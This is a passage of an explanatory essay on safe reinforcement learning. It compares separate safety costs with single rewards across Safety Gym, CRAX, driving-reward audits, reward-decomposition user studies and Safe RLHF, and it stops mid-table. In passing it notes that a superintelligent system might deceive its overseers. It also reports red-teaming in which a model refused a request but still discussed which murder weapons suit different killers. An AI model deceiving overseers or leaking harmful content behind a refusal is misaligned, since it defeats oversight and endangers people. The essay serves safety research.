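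A single score could easily have hidden the failure. If the researchers had published only the return minus $w$ times the violation, CPO would have ranked above both multiplier methods for any $w$ below about 0.79 and below both for any $w$ above about 0.96. The ranking would have reflected the choice of $w$ more than CPO's performance. On a smaller set of six environments, which Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with little computing power, CPO had a return of 1.021, slightly higher than PPO's, and a violation of 0.573.

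Separate figures also show when a robot mostly stays within the safety limit but barely does its task. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021, but its return was 0.0. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was little better, at 0.054. Someone who saw only the safety figures would have thought both methods worked.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that it is hard to explain what a single number combining safety cost and task reward means, whereas separate numbers let people monitor safety and task performance individually.

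Their experiments show why keeping safety costs separate from reward also matters after training. They took policies with almost no violations and added small, deliberately harmful errors to what the robots sensed. Violations rose sharply, but on several tasks the reward stayed level or went up, so an operator who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

This can happen in any problem where breaking the limit increases reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that meets the limit, so every tempting policy must break the limit. If a system is already close to the best safe performance, an unexplained jump in reward is therefore a warning sign. The best safe policy also tends to use its whole allowance, as the delivery car does at 0.01 collisions per trip, which leaves no margin for error.

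The Safety Gym experiments have an important limitation as evidence for separation. PPO and TRPO had no cost term, so the table compares a cost limit with ignoring safety. It cannot show that a limit works better than a penalty with a well-chosen weight.

Ray and colleagues also merged all the hazards into one constraint in their experiments, although the environment recorded which kind of hazard caused each cost. The training algorithms received a cost of 1 for any unsafe step, whatever the cause, and the published results use the same combined measure. A robot that avoids pillars but breaks vases could therefore score the same as one that does the reverse.

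### A later comparison with a fixed penalty

Safety Gym influenced which methods researchers developed next. Belouadah and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple methods can match or beat more elaborate ones like CPO, and they say such evidence motivated work on multipliers. In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues published an extended version, Safety-Gymnasium, which became the most widely used benchmark for safe robot control.

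*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster benchmark in the same tradition. It runs on graphics processors and takes two weeks to finish a set of experiments that would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks with three levels each. In one task, a humanoid robot has to move forward under a low ceiling. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground.

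Their experiments include the comparison that Safety Gym lacked. One version of PPO subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.0, and six other methods work with a limit of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on every task and level:

| Method | How it handles cost | Cases within the limit (of 24) | Highest average cost in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
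| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 1,245 |
| PPOCost | fixed penalty weight of 1.0 | 12 | 418 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | multiplier | 23 | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | multiplier that also reacts to the size and trend of the violation | 19 | 26.5 |
| Sauté PPO | shows the policy its remaining allowance | 6 | 481 |
| P3O | raises a penalty while the policy is over the limit | 17 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | keeps updates small and bounds the expected cost | 20 | 32.5 |
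| CRPO | switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 |

How far each method exceeded the cost limit matters as much as how often. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once, by 0.3. When the fixed penalty exceeded it, the average cost was between 33.8 and 418. The same penalty weight was far too strict on the middle level of a task with a speed limit, where it produced an average cost of 0.4 when 25 was allowed.

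This is good evidence that one penalty weight does not suit many tasks. It is weaker evidence against penalties in general, because Tomilin and colleagues report no search for a better weight, although they did vary the safety settings of several limit-based methods. A developer who tuned the weight for each task would probably have met more of the limits, but PPO-Lagrangian met 23 with the same settings on every task.

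Having a limit was not enough by itself, however. Sauté PPO had one and still did worse than the fixed penalty. The limit was also sometimes easy to meet, since even plain PPO stayed within it in three cases. PPO-Lagrangian gave up a lot of reward to stay within the limit. On the hardest version of the Goal task, it earned a reward of 7, while P3O earned 56 and also met the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues then changed the limit to 15 and to 35 and retrained PPO-Lagrangian, which adapted reliably to the new limits on every task. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it, which is useful to know when deciding how strict a requirement should be.

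### How often methods still break their limits

These results describe finished policies, and the same methods did worse during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far the average cost exceeded the limit over all of training on the easiest level. On the task with the speed limit, P3O overshot by more than 25 on average, so its typical cost was more than double the limit. Its final policy had an average cost of 19.3, so a table of final scores would not show the earlier violations.

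The number of training runs also affects how much anyone can conclude. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest level to see how quickly results settle. The margin of error was about 40 per cent of the average score with three runs and 22 per cent with five. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment. Averaging over 18 environments helps, and CPO's failure is too large to be an accident, but the small difference in violations between the two multiplier methods (0.026 and 0.018) probably means little.

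An average cost within the limit can still include many unsafe episodes. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) applies a stricter test to eleven methods, including the one it proposes. It sets the limit to zero and measures the share of episodes with no violation. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks at the highest difficulty, that share ranged from 15 to 89 per cent. For PPO-Lagrangian, it was 47 per cent with the Point robot and 45 per cent with Car.

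The method with the highest share, C-TRPO, earned negative rewards on both tasks. Wagner and colleagues' own method earned positive rewards, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Some problems are much easier. Five of the eleven methods had virtually no unsafe episodes when controlling a one-legged hopping robot that had to stay below a speed limit.

Multipliers are particularly hard to use with a cost limit of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so the multiplier can never fall. If it starts too low, the policy is unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, it stays too high. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when a policy is in use, since even the methods designed to stay within the limit fell well short of perfect safety on the harder tasks.

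They also object to the limit of 25. They argue that a positive limit makes sense for wear or battery use, but that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. When they raised the limit from 0 to 15, the other methods used the extra allowance on the easier tasks, which made them much less safe for little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

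The objection shows a weakness in how the field uses limits. Ray and colleagues justified a limit as the point where a requirement is satisfied, but their experiments don't show that 25 is such a point. *CRAX* uses the same number for episodes of 200 and 2,000 steps. A limit of 25 works as a convention for comparing algorithms, but an auditor should not treat it as a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

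A limit of zero is clearer, though harder to verify. A single violation proves that the policy broke it, but an auditor who sees none in 100 episodes can conclude only that the policy fails in at most about 3 per cent of episodes (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level).

The simulator also gives most of these robots clean measurements of their surroundings, which real robots lack. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on camera images instead. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods learned a useful policy. On the other three, the robots earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

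### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss a more basic criticism, that constraints leave the problem of specifying what people want unsolved and only move it from the reward to the cost function. Many safety researchers worry mainly about rewards that seem correct but lead to harmful behaviour. People also have to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make a system just as unsafe.

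In Level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task, the robot receives no cost for hitting the vase, so a policy could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. Keeping a separate cost record makes this omission easier to find, because the record has no entry for vases. But a reader has to know that the environment contains a vase to notice the missing entry.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints can be combined with methods for learning what people want. If a system can learn a reward from human judgments, it can learn a cost the same way. They also suggest that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s gives the learning algorithm useful structure, so it might need less data.

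The Safety Gym paper also suggests that safety costs may transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. If that is right, developers could write and check a safety cost once and reuse it, and auditors could become familiar with it. With a single reward, they would have to re-examine the balance between task and safety for every new task.

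Ray and colleagues present these benefits as conjectures, and their experiments do not test them. The transfer argument is plausible for what a rule means, but less so for how violations are measured. A simulator can register every contact exactly, but a real robot has to detect contact with sensors, and a sensor that works on a factory arm may miss contacts on a delivery vehicle.

Tomilin and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer, reusing the policy instead of the cost. They first trained policies without regard for safety, then continued training with a cost limit. On the hardest version of a robot-arm task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit, although the same approach helped on a walking task. Adding a separate cost late in training may therefore not undo habits the policy learned without one.

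Researchers have taken up the proposal to learn costs from people. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers constraints from preferences and applies the method to robots in Safety-Gymnasium and to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. For the language model, the method learns from people's preferences between written answers. A learned cost can cover harms that nobody could write as a formula, but it is harder to inspect than Safety Gym's rule that touching a vase costs 1, because an auditor has to examine the judgments behind it as well as the number it produces.

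## Whether people can read the trade-offs in a reward

Anyone who has the whole reward formula can work out how much task reward offsets one unit of harm, so outsiders can in principle audit a single reward without a separate safety cost. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published self-driving car rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined 19 papers, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail.

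### How often a car can crash before parking scores higher

Knox and colleagues compare the total reward for three trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third, it never leaves its parking space. They then find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average total reward, which they call the indifference point.

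Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated car to cross a junction. The car lost 0.01 points at every time step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that time runs out after 20, which gives these totals:

- **Successful crossing:** 20 steps cost 0.2 and arriving earns 1, for a total of 0.8.
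- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1 and the collision costs 10, for a total of −10.1.
- **Parked:** 100 steps cost 1, for a total of −1.

If the car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and parking score the same when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p)$$

The solution is $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835. A car that crashes on one attempt in six therefore scores about as well as a parked car. To turn this into a distance, Knox and colleagues count the successful trips per crash, add the half trip that ends in the crash, and multiply by the length $L$ of a trip:

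$$\text{distance per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

The crossing is about 20 metres long, so the result is one collision every 110 metres.

Few people would guess this from the formula, because a penalty of 10 for a crash looks strict beside a reward of 1 for arriving. The parked car loses points for waiting, and a successful crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, so five successes almost make up for a crash.

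Nine of the ten papers described tasks in which the car could crash, but only two of those nine rewards had an indifference point. In the other seven, even the trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked, so driving scored higher however often the car crashed. For example, the reward in Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) added the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000 points. Hitting another vehicle subtracts 100 points and a second in the wrong lane subtracts another 1,000, so the trip still scores 16,900 points, compared with zero for staying parked.

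The strictest of the nine rewards had its indifference point, where driving and parking score equally, at about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even under this reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking.

The comparison is uneven because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues had to assume many trip lengths and speeds. These problems could not plausibly explain a factor of 2,000. The junction reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to reach even the drunk teenagers' rate of roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision.

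The result also depends on numbers outside the reward formula. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view of the junction. With that time limit and everything else unchanged, the parked car scores −3, and the indifference point falls to one collision every 47 metres. An auditor who had the formula but not the time limit would get the wrong answer. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the other nine research teams.

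One practical reason for a low crash penalty is that a car crashes often early in training, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They want the designer to state the true value from the beginning so that people can check it.

### Eight checks on a reward

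The indifference point is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the other four is a warning sign.

| Check | What it looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | points for behaviour that usually helps, mixed with points for results | 13 of 19 |
| Wrong preferences | a worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above parking |
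| Wrong risk tolerance | the indifference point accepts too many crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | the trained policy earns points in unwanted ways | no catastrophic cases |
| Missing attributes | a result that matters has no term | no count |
| Redundant attributes | two terms measure the same result | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer adjusts the reward until training works | all 8 whose authors described the process |
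| Incomplete description | readers lack details they need | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the centre of the lane. Avoiding both usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms explicitly separated them from the desired results, so a reader could not tell which points stood for safety and which were hints to speed up learning.

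Trial and error may explain why designers kept such low crash penalties. They adjusted the weights until the car drove acceptably in their own tests, which they could do without working out what the weights meant. Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and training length used in those tests.

An audit of the reward shows what training encourages, but an auditor also needs a separate count of collisions to know how often the trained car crashes. The count alone does not show why it crashes. Of the eight papers with shaping terms, only three reported the total reward, so readers of the other five could not easily tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing increased its reward.

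California already requires companies to report how far their autonomous cars drive per disengagement and, separately, to file a report on every collision. A disengagement occurs each time the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver produces more disengagements and fewer collisions, so either figure alone can mislead.

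They also suggest making a single reward easier to read by expressing every term in money. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A reader could compare the price of a collision in a driving reward with that figure. This would answer part of the case for separate costs, but many people would object to the price itself, and using money would not make it easier to predict how many collisions will result.

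Specialists also benefit from help with reading rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. The researchers offered a score from −1 to 1 for how closely a reward's ranking of possible outcomes matches a person's ranking. The sample was very small, but with the score, practitioners were 41 per cent more successful at choosing rewards that led to good policies than when they had only the reward functions.

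### Several rewards in place of one

The designers whose reward functions Knox and colleagues audited had fixed every trade-off before training began. They could instead have kept the objectives separate by using multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a vector of rewards (one number for each objective) and can learn a set of policies that suit different preferences.

In 2021, researchers began to dispute whether advanced AI needs such vectors. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize a single reward. They accepted that agents have several objectives but held that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single reward doesn't adequately account for intelligence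 and is a risky basis for building it.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that keeping values separate makes an agent's failures easier to explain. When something goes wrong with a single-reward agent, people can find out little more than what the agent perceived and that its action had the highest expected score. With separate values, they can also find out what the agent gave up, for what gain, and what would have happened under a different trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues add that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for its use, so the people who are responsible need to see the available trade-offs.

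They also argue that preferences change. An agent that has learned policies for many preferences can switch when its owners change their minds, whereas an agent trained only on a total reward has to learn again. Knox and colleagues give the example of an operator who can change the weight on fuel use when petrol becomes more expensive, if fuel use is a separate objective.

The argument about safety starts from an example in *Reward is enough*, in which an agent earns one point for each round pebble it collects. In pursuing pebbles, the agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Silver and colleagues offered this as a path to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues thought it closely resembled a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They propose that developers give agents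 explicit objectives for safety and ethics, and that people regularly review the results and adjust the trade-off.

They think separate objectives would also help an agent recognize when to hand a decision to a person. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production, it can detect that it is uncertain about the trade-off and ask someone or shut down.

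The argument about explanation is the most convincing of these, but separate rewards only make an explanation possible; they don't provide one. Rajapakse (2026) notes in *TREX* that the reasons behind a multi-objective agent's trade-offs are still unclear because the policy is a neural network, and that most explanation methods assume a single reward. TREX tries to explain the trade-offs by tracing the agent's behaviour to particular stretches of its past experience.

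The safety argument is weaker. An agent that collects pebbles is no safer with ten objectives than with one if none of them covers harm to people. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, however its rewards are structured.

A more general objection is that somebody still has to choose. The agent can follow only one policy at a time, and picking one from the set means ranking the trade-offs. In Vamplew and colleagues' own plan, the finished system makes this choice using a utility function or a similar rule. Knox and colleagues note that their checks apply equally to that choice and to an ordinary reward. With vector rewards, however, people can choose after seeing the collisions and delivery times of finished policies, which is easier than guessing what a weight will lead to. Setting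 a limit is easier still, since they need to decide only which collision rates are acceptable.

### Putting safety first in a strict order

Vamplew and colleagues say that a weighted sum cannot reach some of the best trade-offs. For average rewards and costs, allowing the policy to randomize largely removes this problem, as Paternain and colleagues' theorem shows. The objection is harder to answer for Vamplew and colleagues' other example, lexicographic order.

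A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If collisions come first and pay second, the policy with fewer collisions always ranks higher, and pay matters only when two policies have the same number of collisions.

Suppose the delivery car's reward is 6 for the slow route and 10 for the fast one. Under a weighted sum with a penalty of 100 per collision, the car takes the slow route, but it switches if the reward for the fast route rises above 11. Under the lexicographic order, it stays on the slow route even if the reward for the fast one is a million.

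When the options are limited, a large enough weight on collisions can reproduce a ranking that puts collision rate first and uses task reward only to break ties. If task reward never varies by more than 10 and any two collision rates that differ are at least 0.01 apart, every weight above 10/0.01 = 1,000 gives that ranking. But if collision rates can be arbitrarily close, any given weight will rank some pair of policies incorrectly.

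More complicated formulas can't match the order either. Suppose one gave every combination of collision rate and pay a single score that matched it. At each collision rate, the scores for low and high pay would mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different rates could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other did. That is impossible, because there are more possible collision rates than fractions. A numbered list can include every fraction but not every number between 0 and 1.

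A lexicographic order is very easy to read, since its whole rule is that no amount of pay justifies more collisions. It is also extreme. If the slow route had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and the car could stay parked, the car would never make a delivery. Pay would also almost never count, because two measured collision rates are rarely exactly equal. A designer can fix both problems by treating all rates below some level as equally good, but that level is then a limit on the collision rate.

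### Breaking a prediction into bars

Separate rewards can also help people understand an agent that still maximizes the total. Many agents choose actions by estimating a Q-value, the total future reward they can expect if they take a particular action now and then follow their policy. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

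Here $c$ stands for a type of reward, such as pay or collisions. The agent takes the action with the highest total, and a screen shows people one bar for each type.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed showing how two actions differ on each part of the reward, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. For the delivery car with a penalty of 100, the slow route gains 5 points on collisions and loses 4 on pay, which explains why the car prefers it by one point. When the reward has many parts, their method keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If the slow route also gained half a point on tyre wear, the explanation would leave that out, because the 5 points gained on collisions already outweigh the 4 lost on pay.

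Their evidence comes from case studies meant for experts, and it includes a warning about how developers train the components. One popular method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each component as if that component alone would choose all later actions:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent has just received, and $s'$ is the next state. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate bars showed that it did this because the gold component predicted that the agent would collect some gold before returning for the treasure, although it never did.

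This error matters for safety. A component that contains only crash penalties has its highest value when the car avoids crashing, so under HRA it predicts the penalties for the safest possible driving from that point on. The bar for crashes would therefore look reassuringly small even if the car will actually drive fast and crash.

Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by updating every component with the action that has the highest total:

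$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

With this update, each component provably converges to its correct value when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, though in the grid world the components came very close to the correct values.

### What people learned from the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw either six reward bars for each action, saliency maps, which highlight what the agent's network responds to, or both. Participants predicted the agent's next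 move 14 times during the game and described at the end how it made decisions.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither ($F(1,59) = 8.37$, $p = 0.005$). The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who did not was also significant ($F(1,122) = 6.45$, $p = 0.012$). Both effects are modest. In the second comparison, the bars accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

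The reward bars did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On another, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

One result comes close to oversight, because some participants noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for attacking its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, because during training it had sometimes attacked friends at random. All eight participants who noticed had seen the reward bars. A single total would have hidden the flaw, but most people who saw the bars still missed it.

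Septon, Huber and colleagues later tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). They analysed answers from 127 people who watched a simulated car on a highway and 159 who watched an agent play Pacman. Some participants saw reward bars beside still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The bars improved accuracy in both settings. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When asked which it valued more, participants with the bars answered correctly 44 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes, compared with 18 or 26 per cent for those without them.

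*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the highway setting again and added videos of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action. The first of its two experiments compared separate groups totaling 115 people. In the second, 49 people tried each kind of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct answers, first experiment | Correct answers, second experiment |
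|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos of the alternative | 64% | 63% |

The combined explanation was significantly better than either one alone. But 26 of the 49 people in the second experiment ranked it last, and people in the first experiment who saw only the scenes were no less satisfied. A company that chose its monitoring display by asking operators which they liked could easily choose a worse one.

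Neither highway study tested whether people could see a trade-off between speed and safety. All the cars lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars showed only speed, lane changes and driving in the right-hand lane. A participant could answer every question correctly without learning that one car earned 8 points for speed, more than it lost for a crash. In Pacman, the bars included dying, and Septon and colleagues had cut the weight on dying to a hundredth of its normal value for two of the three agents. Asking people to spot those two agents would have been a good safety question, but the priorities they had to identify concerned pills and ghosts.

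Both studies also trained their agents with HRA. The bars correctly showed the numbers the agent added up to choose its action, but those numbers may have been poor predictions of what would happen next.

### Judging a plan with its collisions listed

The experiment closest to a safety test used a robot that plans a delivery through a building. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, showed participants a route with separate figures for travel time, expected collisions and how much the robot would intrude on private areas. Participants also received a price for each measure, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and had to decide whether the route was the best available at those prices. In half the cases a better route existed, because the robot had planned with different priorities.

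Of the 99 participants whose answers counted, 49 saw only the route and its separate figures. The other 50 also saw up to three alternatives, with an explanation of what each would gain and lose. A typical explanation might be that the robot rejected a route five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. Seeing the alternatives and explanations made the odds of a correct answer 3.8 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

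The results were more worrying when the robot had the wrong priorities. According to Sukkerd and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant who saw only the separate figures would recognize the robot's route as wrong about 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. One who also saw the alternatives would recognize it about 75 per cent of the time. Participants were just as confident when the robot's priorities were wrong as when they were right.

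So separate figures did not give people enough information to judge a trade-off. Participants could see that a route had 0.8 expected collisions, but not whether another route would have had fewer for a reasonable amount of extra time. Because every participant saw the separate figures, the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done with only a total.

None of these experiments tested whether people could notice that an agent had broken a safety limit. In the delivery study by Sukkerd and colleagues, a route with many collisions could be the right answer if the penalty per collision was low enough. With a limit of 0.5 expected collisions, a participant could have rejected the route with 0.8 without seeing any alternatives, which should be an easier judgement.

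## Safe RLHF, a language model trained with a separate cost model

A developer can't count the harm in a written answer the way a delivery company counts collisions, so a separate safety cost for a language model has to come from a second model trained to estimate it from people's judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to do this within reinforcement learning from human feedback and to limit the estimated cost. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test questions, and trained it in three rounds.

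### Judging help and harm separately

Dai and colleagues took their labelling scheme from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators first check each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and financial crime, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk of any kind. They then rank two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

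One example is a question about how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better organized. The second answer is more helpful but also more harmful.

To test whether separating helpfulness from safety helps, Dai and colleagues also collected single overall preferences. Annotators agreed 61.65 per cent of the time on these, compared with 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate labels but less than 80 per cent of the combined ones. The separate labels are better, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons used to train the cost model.

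### How the cost model learns where zero is

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and from the safe or unsafe labels. For each pair of answers, where annotators ranked $w$ as more harmful than $l$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(C_w - C_l) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_w C_w) \;-\; \log \sigma(s_l C_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

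Here $C$ is the cost that the model assigns to an answer, and $s$ is +1 if annotators marked the answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The term with $C_w - C_l$ shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. The two terms with $s$ shrink as the costs of unsafe answers rise above zero and the costs of safe answers fall below it.

Suppose the cost model gives the refusal a cost of −2 and the harmful answer a cost of 3. The three terms add up to 0.18. Adding 4 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, because the gap between the answers is still 5. But the refusal's cost is now 2, on the unsafe side of zero, and the sum rises to 2.13. The labels therefore fix the position of zero. Without them, the costs would show only which answers are worse than others, and a limit of zero would have no connection to harm.

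Dai and colleagues also tried taking the cost from a plain safety classifier, without rankings, but this reduced harm much less effectively. They say the rankings give training a direction and the safety labels let the multiplier respond to whether the model is safe.

On test data, the first-round cost model gave 95.62 per cent of answers a score with the correct sign. This fell to 84.54 per cent in the second round and was 85.88 per cent in the third. In each round, the cost model ranked about three quarters of the pairs correctly.

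### The limit and the three rounds

The original goal was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces it, using a variant of the usual update:

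$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

In the third round, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.04. If the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit, the multiplier rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −5, the multiplier falls to 0.92. The training algorithm divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, so a multiplier of 1 gives helpfulness and harm equal weight, and a multiplier of 3 gives harm three quarters of the weight.

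In each round, the current model wrote answers, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then trained the language model again. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set. In some of these cases, the model refused a request but still gave harmful information. For example, the first-round model declined to name an ideal murder weapon but discussed which weapons would suit different killers.

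After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. This is strong evidence because people labelled the answers, so the result doesn't depend on the cost model that guided the training. Human evaluators also compared the models' answers in pairs, and these comparisons were used to calculate Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the gains were 245 and 268.

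Both qualities improved partly because Alpaca-7B started low, having had no training on human preferences. Each round also added new prompts and labels as well as changing the limit, so the fall to 2.45 per cent reflects the effect of the whole procedure.

### Seven fixed weights against a multiplier

A smaller experiment is more useful for choosing between a limit and a penalty. Dai and colleagues trained the language model on $R - \nu C$ with a fixed weight $\nu$, a method they call reward shaping. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of Alpaca-7B.

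Training with a weight of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier. Dai and colleagues say the multiplier helps because it falls once the model meets the limit, which prevents training from pushing harmlessness further than necessary. A fixed weight has to suit both the start of training, when half the answers are harmful, and the end, when few are.

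This is a fairer test than the one in *CRAX*, where Tomilin and colleagues tried only one penalty weight, or the Safety Gym experiments, which had no penalty. But it covers only one starting model and no weight between 2 and 5. Paternain and colleagues' theorem also suggests that, with ideal training, some fixed weight should come close to matching the multiplier's results. None of the seven reasonable weights tried here did, and a developer would have had to pay for all seven runs.

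A weighted sum of two separate scores is still more informative than a single preference score. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the combined preferences, its helpfulness improved notably, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. A developer who trained a model this way would also have no cost curve to help them see the problem.

With Safe RLHF, the developer can plot the average cost and the multiplier together during training. As with the building controller, a multiplier that keeps climbing is a warning that the model may be unable to meet its limit. If the cost stays at the limit and the multiplier settles well above zero, the model could become more helpful only by becoming more harmful. If the cost is below the limit and the multiplier is falling, the safety limit is no longer restricting helpfulness.

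The curves are harder to compare between rounds, because each round has a new cost model with its own scale. A cost of −3 in the second round may not mean the same as −3 in the third. Dai and colleagues therefore trained an additional cost model on data from all three rounds and used it to compare the finished models.

The scale also makes the limit harder for outsiders to interpret. A limit of one collision per hundred trips is easy to understand, but a limit of −3 means little without the cost model. According to the label terms in the training formula, an answer with a cost of −3 has about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. A model with an average cost of −3 can give unsafe answers more or less often than that, because its individual answers can be far from the average.

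### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose two language models answer the same four prompts, and the cost model scores their answers as follows:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how vaccines work | −9 | −2 |
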